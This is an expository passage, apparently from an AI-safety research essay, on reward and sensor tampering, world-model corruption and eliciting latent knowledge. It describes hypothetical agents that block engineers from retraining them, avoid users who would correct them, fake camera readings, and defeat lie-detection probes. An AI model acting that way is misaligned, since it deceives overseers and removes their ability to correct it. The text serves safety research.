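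The agent predicts the rigged reading correctly and then interprets it as if it were genuine. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. It keeps only the utility functions that would have produced the reward it received, so its estimate of how well it has done always equals that reward.

They correct this with a constraint. The agent has one set of probabilities for the rewards it expects to receive, which takes tampering into account, and another for the rewards implied by its current beliefs about utility. It may take an action only if the two sets agree. In the chess example, once the sensor is fixed at 1, a reward of 1 has probability 1 in the first set and 1/3 in the second, so the constraint rules out fixing the sensor.

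Any permitted action leaves the agent's expected belief about the utility function equal to its present belief, the same rule as in the derivation above. The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't tell you that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Holding up a picture of milk as you open the door would break the rule, since you would know in advance what you would conclude.

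With the constraint in place, the chess agent values losing at −1/3 and a neutral result at 0, so it tries not to lose. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, combining five situations with four settings of the reward sensor. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always picked a state where the sensor gave the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent could choose only permitted actions, which under most parameter settings did not include tampering.

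The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering, but it does require two sets of probabilities that agree whenever the sensor is accurate. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open question. They also say that an agent that correctly modelled how its sensors could distort the reward would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear that such an agent would be too hard to specify in most cases.

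An agent might instead learn how its sensors can be distorted, and it has a good chance of doing so if it can undo the distortion. Hibbard's agent discovered that the lamp was separate from its observation by turning the switch on and off. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, a fifth visit to the tile clears the agent's view. Everitt and colleagues argue that training a model to predict future observations therefore favors keeping track of the real diamonds, because their positions will affect what the agent sees once the fakes are gone.

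A permanent distortion gives such a model less evidence about the true state of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that if no future observation could reveal progress on the task, training a model only to predict observations does not push it to represent that progress. A picture of a diamond glued over the agent's only camera comes close to this case. A model that predicts "diamond" at every step will always be right, whatever it represents about the floor. If the agent has never seen a picture removed from a lens, it may have no way to tell a picture of a diamond from a diamond. Supervised experience with reversible tampering during training might therefore make prediction-based reward safer, though it would also show the agent how to tamper.

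### When the reward jumps at a threshold

Designers often prefer rules with a cut-off. They might count a diamond as delivered once the model's probability of delivery exceeds 75%, or penalise a robot once the model's probability that the robot has caused a leak exceeds 50%. These rewards are still prediction-based, but they aren't linear in the probability, so the average reward can change even though the average probability doesn't.

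The table gives the expected reward from one look for an agent that starts with a belief of 0.3 and fully understands what it has done to its camera. The camera detects leaks as reliably as it detects diamonds. The agent tampers by taping up a picture of a diamond in the first three rows and by covering the lens in the last row.

| Reward rule | Honest look | Tampered camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the camera shows a diamond | 0.34 | 1 |
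| The probability that a diamond is in place | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 if that probability is above 0.75 | 0.34 | 0 |
| −1 if the probability of a leak is above 0.5 | −0.34 | 0 |

The bonus in the third row makes the agent prefer looking through the uncovered lens to taping over it, because its belief in a leak must rise from 0.3 to above 0.75 and only real evidence can raise it. The penalty in the fourth row makes the agent prefer to cover the lens. If it looks with the lens uncovered, there is a 34% chance that its belief in a leak will rise to 0.79 and trigger the penalty. With the lens covered, the belief stays at 0.3 and the agent avoids the penalty. A better model would not remove this motive, because the agent has no false beliefs. It knows that there may be a leak and gains by not finding out.

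Whether a threshold makes the agent want to look depends on its initial belief. If the agent is already 80% sure that the diamond is in place, it is certain to collect the bonus with the lens covered. With the lens uncovered, it would see a diamond only 74% of the time, and otherwise its belief would drop to 31%, so it prefers not to look. In the leak example, an agent that is already 70% sure there is a leak will receive the penalty unless new evidence lowers that belief, so it wants to look.

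Even the agent that needs evidence to earn its bonus has a motive to make its camera less accurate. Starting from a belief of 0.3, it would earn the bonus 30% of the time with a perfect camera and 34% of the time with the unreliable one. It would do better still with a camera that always shows a diamond when one is there and also shows one 14% of the time when there is none. That camera shows a diamond 39.8% of the time, and each time the agent's belief rises to just over 0.75. If the agent could adjust its own camera, it would add as many false positives as possible while still keeping its belief above the threshold whenever the camera shows a diamond. Economists study a similar problem, in which one party chooses what evidence a rational audience will see, under the name *Bayesian persuasion*.

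Research on POMDPs contains the general form of these results, although it usually deals with sensing and control rather than tampering. Araya-López and colleagues study rewards that depend nonlinearly on belief, for tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to know something. They concentrate on convex rewards, which are high when the agent is nearly certain and low when it is unsure. An informative observation never lowers the expected value of a convex reward, and never raises that of a concave reward, whose graph bends downwards. The linear formula is both convex and concave, so neither honest nor false observations change its average.

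*POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) gives two rewards that differ only in sign. The first is the distance between the agent's belief and complete uncertainty, found by adding the absolute differences in probability over all states. For the diamond, a belief of 0.3 has a distance of |0.3 − 0.5| + |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.4. Looking through the uncovered camera raises the expected distance to 0.8, so the agent has a reason to look. With the sign reversed, looking lowers the expected reward from −0.4 to −0.8, so the agent has a reason to cover the camera. Molloy notes that some designers want more uncertainty, for instance in covert or privacy-preserving control, and that most rewards that are highest at maximum uncertainty are concave.

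*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) uses a threshold reward, which the agent receives whenever it assigns a probability above some level α to any single location of a visitor. Because the reward jumps at α, it is neither convex nor concave over the whole range of beliefs, so the agent may have an incentive to gather evidence at one moment and to avoid it at the next.

A convex reward favors certainty, which might lead an agent to protect its sensors, but the agent can also become more certain by changing the world. For example, a robot rewarded for knowing where a visitor is could lock the visitor in a room. The linear rule avoids this side effect as well. In the leak example, the designer could penalize the robot in proportion to the probability that it has caused a leak. The expected penalty would then be 0.3 whether or not the robot looks, and the robot could reduce it only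 by making a leak less likely or by repairing one.

The designer can follow this advice only if the belief state is a list of probabilities to multiply by *R*(*s*). In many trained systems, the belief state is the internal activity of a neural network, and the reward function may be a second network that takes this activity as input. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the second network responds in proportion to the probabilities the first represents, so the reward function could contain steep jumps that nobody chose.

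## Can an agent gain by corrupting its own beliefs?

An agent with prediction-based reward gains nothing from taping over its camera if its world model accounts for the tape, but it might still gain by tampering with the model. Whether it does depends on how it chooses its actions. An agent that plans ahead and scores each plan with its current model gains nothing from corrupting that model later, but one that learns from the rewards it receives can gain, and may come to deceive itself without planning to.

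### Scoring the future with the present model

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and assigns a probability of 0.3 to a diamond being in place. Its reward at each step equals that probability. It can fetch a diamond, which takes three steps and makes it certain that one is in place. Or it can spend one step installing a false model that always reports a diamond. The robot can predict the results of both plans, but their scores depend on which model it uses to score them.

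| Plan | Total, scored with the present model | Total, scored with whichever model is installed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a diamond | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Install the false model | 3.0 | 9.3 |

A parent whose son is missing is in a similar position if someone offers her a pill that would convince her he is safe. She can predict that the pill would comfort her and still refuse it, because she currently believes it would do nothing for her son.

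Everitt and colleagues build this kind of scoring into their version of prediction-based reward. At time *t*, the agent chooses the plan π with the highest value of

*V* = E[ Σᵢ *R*(*b*ᵢ) | *b*ₜ, θₜ, π ],

where θₜ is the world model it has at that moment. The agent uses θₜ to work out every future belief state *b*ᵢ, even for times when a different model will be running. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 proposed that a program able to rewrite its own reward function should judge simulated futures with the reward function it currently has.

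### The same belief in two codes

A world model can also change without tampering, for example through further training, and the change can alter an agent's behaviour even if the new model is just as accurate. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model assigns a 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2, and encodes this belief as (0.9, 0.1). Another model encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), for instance by listing the states in the opposite order.

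Suppose that in the original model state 1 means the diamond is in place, and that the reward function returns the first number. The reward is then 0.9 with one model and 0.1 with the other, even though neither model is mistaken and nothing in the world has changed. If the robot makes sure that the diamond is in place, the original model gives (1, 0) and a reward of 1, while the replacement gives (0, 1) and a reward of 0. With the replacement installed, the robot therefore earns the most reward by taking the diamond away.

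Now suppose the diamond is already in place, ten steps remain, and engineers will install the replacement model after the fifth. The robot could block the engineers but would lose 1 reward by doing so. If it foresees that it will remove the diamond once the new model is running, it expects 5 reward from letting them proceed and 9 from blocking them, so it blocks them. If it plans as though it will keep choosing actions with its present model, it expects 10 from letting them proceed and 9 from blocking them, so it lets them proceed.

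Everitt and colleagues call an agent *TI-considering* if it takes such changes in its own later choices into account, and *TI-ignoring* if it doesn't (TI stands for time-inconsistency). They make a claim about each:

- Claim 8: a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model.
- Claim 9: a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its world model.

Retraining changes a model, so an agent with a motive to preserve its model may also have a motive to resist retraining. But the agent could accept the new model and change its reward function to match, for instance by reading the second number instead of the first. It might also welcome an update that it expects to improve its later decisions by its present standard.

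Everitt and colleagues show the same contrast in a gridworld where the reward function can change. The agent starts with a mistaken reward for collecting rocks, and visiting the user corrects this to a reward for collecting diamonds. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. But because it ignores future changes, the TI-ignoring agent may carry rocks to the goal area and then have to clear them out later, and it has no reason to protect itself from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to guard against accidents or to let the user make corrections.

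### What the claims assume

Both claims assume the world model is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a building manager reads the robot's belief state every evening and unlocks the supply cupboard if the robot believes the office is clean. A false belief then gets the robot supplies that are useful even according to its present model. An engineer who inspects a model and acts on what she finds also makes it less private.

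The claims also assume a fixed reward function. If the agent can rewrite that function, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it evaluate the future using its current reward function as well as its current model.

Claim 9 also requires designing the agent so that it does not plan to use later models as information about the world. A model trained on next month's data will contain facts about next month, so an agent that expected to consult that model could have a reason to influence what the model learns.

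Neither claim requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. But prediction-based reward can't solve sensor tampering without correct interpretation, since the agent could seek out beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

### Learning by trial and error

A trial-and-error learner repeats whatever was followed by high reward, and the model running at the time determines that reward.

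Suppose a cleaning robot can adjust how much evidence its world model needs before it reports a stain, so that it can cope with poor light. At the usual setting, its reward averages 0.6. At a higher setting, the model misses faint stains and the reward averages 0.8. The robot occasionally tries the higher setting, each time moving its estimate of that setting's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. If the estimate starts at 0.6, ten trials bring it to about 0.73, and the robot comes to prefer the higher setting. It may later try an even higher one. It never predicts that its beliefs will become less accurate, or represents what it is doing as deception.

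A planner that evaluated the lenient setting with its current model would predict no gain, because the same stains would still be on the floor. But many planners look only a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate what follows, so inflated rewards can still lead them to choose that setting habitually, as they could with the tape.

Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some trial-and-error methods resemble one of their two kinds of agent. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for later changes in behaviour, while Q-learning, which learns from the best next action available, may naturally ignore them. But the choice of method doesn't determine which model computes the reward, so to give a Q-learner the protection of Claim 9, the designer would also have to stop a corrupted model from supplying the learner's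 rewards.

An agent can also bias its model through its choice of experiences. Imagine an office where five of the six rooms in the east wing are clean, but only one of the four in the west wing is. If a robot patrols only the east wing, and its model treats the rooms it sees as typical of the building, the model will estimate that 83% of rooms are clean instead of 60%, even though nobody has tampered with the camera or the model. A trial-and-error learner could come to favour the east wing because the reward is higher after it goes there. A model that accounted for the choice of route would keep a separate estimate for the west wing, so the robot would gain nothing by avoiding it.

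These examples are arguments about what learning could do, and how often it happens in practice depends on details. The robot has to come across the flattering habit, and the extra reward has to arrive soon enough for the learning method to connect it to the habit.

### Judging the same events twice

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) considers a related problem in an agent that learns from past outcomes. The agent calculates the total utility that followed each of its earlier actions, adds these totals to its history, and learns a model that predicts the total for each possible next action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. Hibbard compares this design to DeepMind's Atari-playing program.

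Hibbard is concerned with an agent corrupting people's values rather than its own beliefs. The agent's utility comes from the values that people assign to events, as simulated by its world model, so it could score higher by making people easier to please. His remedy is to value the same events twice, once by people's values just before an action and once by their values some time after it. If the events are worth 0.5 by the earlier values and 0.8 by the later ones, the difference of 0.3 measures what the agent gained by changing people. In the strictest version, any gain at any later time reduces the action's value to 0. Looser versions use the average gain or its trend.

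He rejects the simpler remedy of judging every action by people's values at one date and moving that date forward as time passes. The agent might then change its own design to stop the date from moving, for much the same reason that the robot blocked the engineers.

A designer could try Hibbard's comparison on the agent's own world model by scoring the same day with the model from before a change and the model from after it. This would catch the lenient stain setting, but it would also penalise a genuine discovery that the office was cleaner than it seemed. A test based on the average gain might work better, since genuine discoveries should include disappointments too. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that his remedy would work, even for his original problem. The remedy depends on how well the agent's model generalises from past actions to future ones, and he suggests that safety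 may have to rest on statistical confidence.

### Why a little optimism can pay

Economists have studied a similar incentive in people. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so a person's happiness today depends partly on what she believes about the future. Optimism makes her happier now but leads her to worse decisions. They ask which beliefs would give her the highest average well-being over her life.

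For an investor who chooses today and consumes the proceeds tomorrow, the formula in *Optimal Expectations* is, apart from a discount factor,

*W* = ½ Σₛ *q*ₛ *u*(*c*ₛ) + ½ Σₛ *p*ₛ *u*(*c*ₛ).

Here *p*ₛ is the true probability of outcome *s*, *q*ₛ is the probability she believes, *c*ₛ is the amount she consumes in that outcome, and *u* is her utility. The first half is her anticipation, so it uses her beliefs, while the second is her actual expected utility, which uses the true probabilities. Her beliefs affect both halves through *c*ₛ, because she invests according to them.

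Take a bet that doubles the stake with probability *p* and otherwise loses it. The investor has one unit of money, and her utility is the natural logarithm of what she ends up with. If she believes that the chance of winning is *q*, her best stake is 2*q* − 1. She ends up with 2*q* if she wins and 2(1 − *q*) if she loses. Her two kinds of utility are therefore

anticipation = *q* ln 2*q* + (1 − *q*) ln 2(1 − *q*)

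real expectation = *p* ln 2*q* + (1 − *p*) ln 2(1 − *q*).

Start with an accurate belief, *q* = *p*, and raise it by a small amount ε. To a first approximation, the changes are

gain in anticipation ≈ ε ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

loss in real expectation ≈ ε² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

The gain is proportional to ε because she moves some probability from losing to winning. The loss is proportional to ε² because she starts from the best possible stake, where a small change in the stake barely lowers her real expectation. If *p* is 0.6, one extra percentage point of optimism raises her anticipation by 0.0043 and lowers her real expectation by 0.0002. Five extra points raise her anticipation by 0.0256 and lower her real expectation by 0.0054.

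In this example, well-being (*W*) peaks when the investor believes that her chance of winning is about 82%. She then stakes nearly two-thirds of her money, whereas with an accurate belief she would stake a fifth. Her real expected utility falls to about −0.12, which is worse than the 0 she would get by not betting.

Brunnermeier and Parker find that the bias favours a person's own position, not good outcomes in general. In one of their examples, an asset's true probability of a good outcome is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of investors believe it is 0.82 and hold the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against the asset.

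The investor doesn't plan any of this. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the bias as hard-wired and unconscious, and assume that she cannot work out the true probabilities. In that respect she resembles the trial-and-error robot more than the planner that rejects the false model. Her final wealth is a safeguard that an AI agent may lack, because it is a *ground-truth signal*, one that reaches her without passing through her beliefs. Without the second half of *W*, which a robot rewarded only through its beliefs doesn't have, nothing would limit her optimism, and in the betting example her well-being would keep rising until she was certain of winning.

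### Do people update their beliefs wishfully?

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated their chances again.

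The information counted as good news if the average was lower than the person's first estimate, and as bad news if it was higher. Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news. The slope relating the size of the revision to the size of the original error was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news. For an error of ten percentage points, these slopes correspond to a revision of about seven points after good news and about three after bad. The participants remembered both kinds of information equally well, so selective memory doesn't explain the gap.

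Part of the gap may come from the method. A person who gives an unusually high estimate will tend to give a lower one next time, even without any news, and unusually high estimates are more likely to fall into the good-news group. Unusually low estimates tend to rise in the same way, but the two effects may not be equal. In *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, people repeated their estimates after 30 minutes without seeing any averages, and the same kind of analysis still found larger revisions for "good news". The *p*-value was 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is suggestive evidence that the method can produce a false bias.

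Another difficulty is that an average can be higher than someone's estimate without being bad news. Suppose a woman puts her own risk of an illness at 20% because she has no family history of it, and correctly believes that the average is 30%. Being told the average gives her no reason to change her estimate, but the 2011 analysis would still record ten percentage points of bad news and a failure to respond.

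Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that the critics' own methods are flawed. They report the bias for both negative and positive events, and find that people follow Bayes' rule more closely after good news. However, according to *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, one study of healthy people found the opposite bias for positive events and another found no bias, although critics objected to the first study's use of simulated probabilities.

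Neutral events are a useful check because wishful thinking should have little effect on beliefs about them. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that people also revise their estimates more when a neutral event turns out to be less likely than they thought, which would suggest that wishful thinking doesn't cause the larger revision. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no such difference. They also argue that most analyses of Burton's data don't support the claim. They were defending a finding from Sharot's laboratory, so an independent test would be more convincing.

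Even if the bias is real, it may not extend to beliefs that experience can quickly correct. Sharot and colleagues tested how people respond to statistics about possible misfortunes, and say they don't know whether the bias would also appear when people experience the outcomes. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory implies that beliefs become more accurate as mistakes do more harm, and they note that weather forecasters and people who publish betting odds make very accurate predictions.

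## Can a reward function find the right quantity inside a learned model?

Researchers can often read facts that don't appear in a learned model's outputs from inside the model. But their methods frequently fail on cases unlike the ones used to develop them, and sensor tampering is likely to produce such cases.

In the earlier examples, we assumed the reward function could look up the probability that a diamond is in place. But when the learned model is a neural network, its belief state is a long list of numbers, with no labels showing which of them, if any, represent the diamond.

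A world model trained to predict the next camera image has to compute that image, so it is easy to read from the model's output whether the camera will show a diamond. The diamond's actual position is only an intermediate step in the computation, and the model may encode it across thousands of numbers, in whatever format helped during training. In ordinary scenes the predicted image agrees with the diamond's actual position, so a designer may not notice which one her reward function uses. If it uses the predicted image, the agent again has a motive to tamper with the camera, as did the robot rewarded for correctly believing that its camera showed a diamond.

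### Describing the goal before the model exists

Hibbard faced this problem because his two-step design needs a utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. A designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can write both the model and the goal by hand, while one who knows nothing about it cannot define such a goal at all. The physical world falls between these extremes. There the designer can write a *specification*, a description in text, pictures, sound recordings or tables of numbers for the agent to match to something in its learned model.

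The match succeeds in one of his worked examples. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent's two sensors show two of them, and the goal refers to the third. The two visible values repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of seven steps, so the agent has to include a third variable in its model. Exactly one variable then fits the goal's description.

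The specification works because Hibbard knew how many unobserved variables the model would have. It would have been ambiguous if there had been two, and would have referred to nothing if there had been none. When nothing matches, he writes, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning to try to find a match. Even after finding one, an agent that keeps learning may later attach the same specification to a different part of its model.

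His more realistic example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. He expects designers to know enough about the world to write specifications that work. He doesn't say how to match a specification to part of the learned model, but points to research on recognising people and objects. That research may be little help against sensor tampering, because photographs of John Smith fit both the part of the model that represents the man and the part that represents pictures of him.

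### When the model's concepts change

A match can also break when the model improves. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things that exist according to its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to a goal when the ontology changes. In one example, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

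Observation-based reward avoids this problem because the sensors produce the same kinds of readings whichever model the agent uses. But de Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. His method looks for a map φ that turns each state *s* of the new model into probabilities over the states *s′* of the old one, together with a second map in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, each model can imitate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as never leaving. A computer search looks for the maps that make the total mismatch smallest, counting both the effects of actions and the sensor readings. The new utility is then

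*U*_new(*s*) = Σ_s′ φ(*s′* | *s*) *U*_old(*s′*).

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle cell of the new corridor about equally between the two middle cells of the old one. The translated goal gives 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

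The method compares states only by what they predict, regardless of how a model labels them, so in principle it could handle the earlier example in which two models encode the same belief in opposite order. But de Blanc calls it ad hoc, and the search is impractical for large models. It also relies on his premise that two models of the same reality will resemble that reality, and therefore each other.

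Comparing predictions can fail when an agent can fool its sensors. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", and the new one adds "convincing fake". The fake produces the same camera image as a diamond, so the search will probably translate it as "diamond", and the agent will value fakes, unless the two behave differently in some way that the old model captures.

### The SmartVault

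In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how designers could get such information out of a trained model. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it.

The system's world model, called the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage should get a good rating.

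Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the room in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor has to take account of the screen to predict what the camera will show, so it contains information that would change people's judgement. More cameras would make cheating harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that makes the footage from every camera look right.

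"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests adding a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A reward computed from those answers would be prediction-based. The designers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, hoping it would also answer correctly about scenes people can't follow.

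This training could produce either of two very different reporters:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them into "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

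| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | In place | In place |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | Gone | Gone |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | Gone | In place |

The training data contain only scenes like those in the first two rows, because people can't label the third kind reliably. Both reporters answer all the training questions correctly, so the data give no reason to favour the translator.

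Labelling mistakes make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a trick fools the labellers in 100 scenes out of 10,000. The direct translator's answers differ from those 100 labels, while the human simulator's answers match all 10,000. An agent rewarded through the human simulator would then get reward for fooling people, even though that reward came from a model that represented what was really happening.

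### A remedy and its counterexample

Better labels would help up to a point. A human operator could stage thefts and label the footage accurately, since she knows what she did. A reporter that imitated a casual viewer would get some of these scenes wrong. But a reporter that imitated a viewer who checks for every known trick could get them all right, and it would still miss a trick that used physics nobody understands.

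Christiano and colleagues also consider a remedy based on the order of the predictor's computations. If the predictor simulates events step by step, a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator needs the rest of the footage, because a late clue, such as a rip in the fake screen, could change a viewer's mind. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses, as well as for its own computation.

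In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to compute the whole scene, reaching the rigged camera at step 20 and the theft at step 60. The direct translator can answer "gone" at step 60, and the human simulator answers "in place" at step 100. Another possible reporter stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that a viewer will think so. It answers "in place" at step 20 and gets the smallest penalty. Viewers' beliefs are correct in the training scenes, so this shortcut causes no errors there, and training may favour it if it ever saves computation.

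The three researchers worked on this problem at the Alignment Research Center, which offered prizes for further ideas in early 2022. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, which describes the main families of proposals and gives counterexamples to them.

In one winning idea, an imagined robber puts up the fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two camera frames. The human simulator's answer then flips from "gone" to "in place", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. Training could penalise such jumps, but only if small changes in the world correspond to small changes in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stored facts as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change its state but would completely change what it represented.

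These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably will. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI systems become. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks fail in these ways.

### Early tests with false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which every measurement can be positive even though the desired outcome hasn't happened. Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where they sometimes don't. The detection methods could use the measurements from both parts, but not the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

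| Outcome to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a diamond is still in a vault after a short Python program has run | The vault's reported hardness, shine and contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
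| Whether a text meets a certain condition | Whether an edited version has three features that the condition should trigger | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Whether a program is correct | Whether it passes each of its test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

In one of the vault programs, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness. Other lines of the program have already changed the code that reports the vault's shine and contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

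Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones, as a small version of the SmartVault's predictor. For most of their methods, they then fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a model's internal activity. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. They used detectors trained on the true outcomes as the upper limit for comparison.

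The most obvious method is to fit the probe to the trusted examples and hope it generalises, much as the SmartVault's designers would train their reporter. On the stories, these probes scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes above the real successes.

Another method did better on the stories by using failed attempts at tampering. If a robber fakes the vault's shine but forgets its hardness, the measurements conflict. The method trains a probe to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones, then applies it to examples where every measurement is positive. It was also the best method on the edited texts, although that set has no failed attempts that leave strong evidence.

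Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how good the best detectors were. In their results section, they report that no method came near the ceiling on the vault programs or the stories, but in their discussion they write that some methods almost matched it on both. On program correctness, even the detectors trained on the true outcomes did badly. The model may not have contained the information, in which case no probe could have found it.

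The researchers built the false measurements into fixed examples, and no agent was searching for ways past the detector. An agent that plans would search, even if only by picking the plan with the best score. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 would lose the diamond, and the readout misjudges 1% of those 900, so that nine failures look like successes. If faking a diamond takes less effort than guarding one, the agent may well choose one of the nine. A readout can therefore be accurate about nearly all plans and still be wrong about the one the agent carries out.

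### What newer methods can read

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 studies language models that lie or hide what they can do. It is relevant to false sensors because in both cases the output is misleading, but the model may contain the right information.

A model can contain information that it doesn't report. In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed a model's answer while the model was writing it. In all 19 models tested, the text after the change became more surprising by the model's own probabilities, but almost none of the models reported the interference. When a model did mention something odd, it made up an innocent cause, such as a typo. Asking a model whether someone has tampered with its data may therefore reveal much less than measuring its internal response. But a rise in surprise shows only that something is unusual, and a reward function would need to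 be based on what is true.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) goes further by identifying which answer a model recognises. It adapts the concealed information test, which looks for a stronger reaction to a real detail of a crime than to invented alternatives. The method compares the model's internal responses to each possible answer to a question, and it doesn't need anyone to label the true answer.

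A third approach retrains the model until it shows what it can do. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments on models that hid their abilities, in some cases behind a password. The researchers trained these models on annotated examples from a weaker model, then used the weaker model to reward them, and recovered almost all of the hidden performance. This is encouraging for designers who know less than the system they are training, although hidden skill at a task is different from hidden knowledge of a broken sensor.

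Results are worse when the test differs from the training examples. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2026, training raised a lie detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but the detector reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of the training. AUROC is the probability that the detector picks out the lie when given one lie and one honest statement. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A reward function that used an inverted probe would reward the agent for the opposite of what the designer wanted.

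Some researchers have had more success by making the model more honest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from fine-tuning models on general anti-deception data and from prompts that encourage honesty.

All these scores depend on knowing what the test models believe, which is hard to establish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier successes and failures are hard to interpret. AISI built 13 test models with hidden beliefs that it could verify from their written reasoning.

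For prediction-based reward, a readout's scores on unfamiliar cases matter most, because the designer can train it only on the tricks she knows, and an agent that gains from tampering will use any trick that works, including new ones. Optimising directly against the readout can also make it fail. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* cites experiments that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero while the harmful behaviour continued.

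### Do useful models share our concepts?

An optimist can reply that "diamond" is not an arbitrary concept. A diamond keeps its shape, moves as one piece and stays where someone leaves it, so a model that tracks diamonds will predict better than one that doesn't. Different models of the same world should therefore arrive at similar concepts, which is close to the premise behind the corridor example. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer. They suggest that once people found the right correspondence between an unfamiliar model and everyday objects, it might be obvious that it was right.

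Some evidence supports this view. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reports that a language model's internal activity often encodes whether a statement is true, and that linear probes can recover this even when the model's output is false. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews similar findings and concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs express it reliably. It proposes using that knowledge by varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model which level applies. Once deployed, the model would be asked to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking it.

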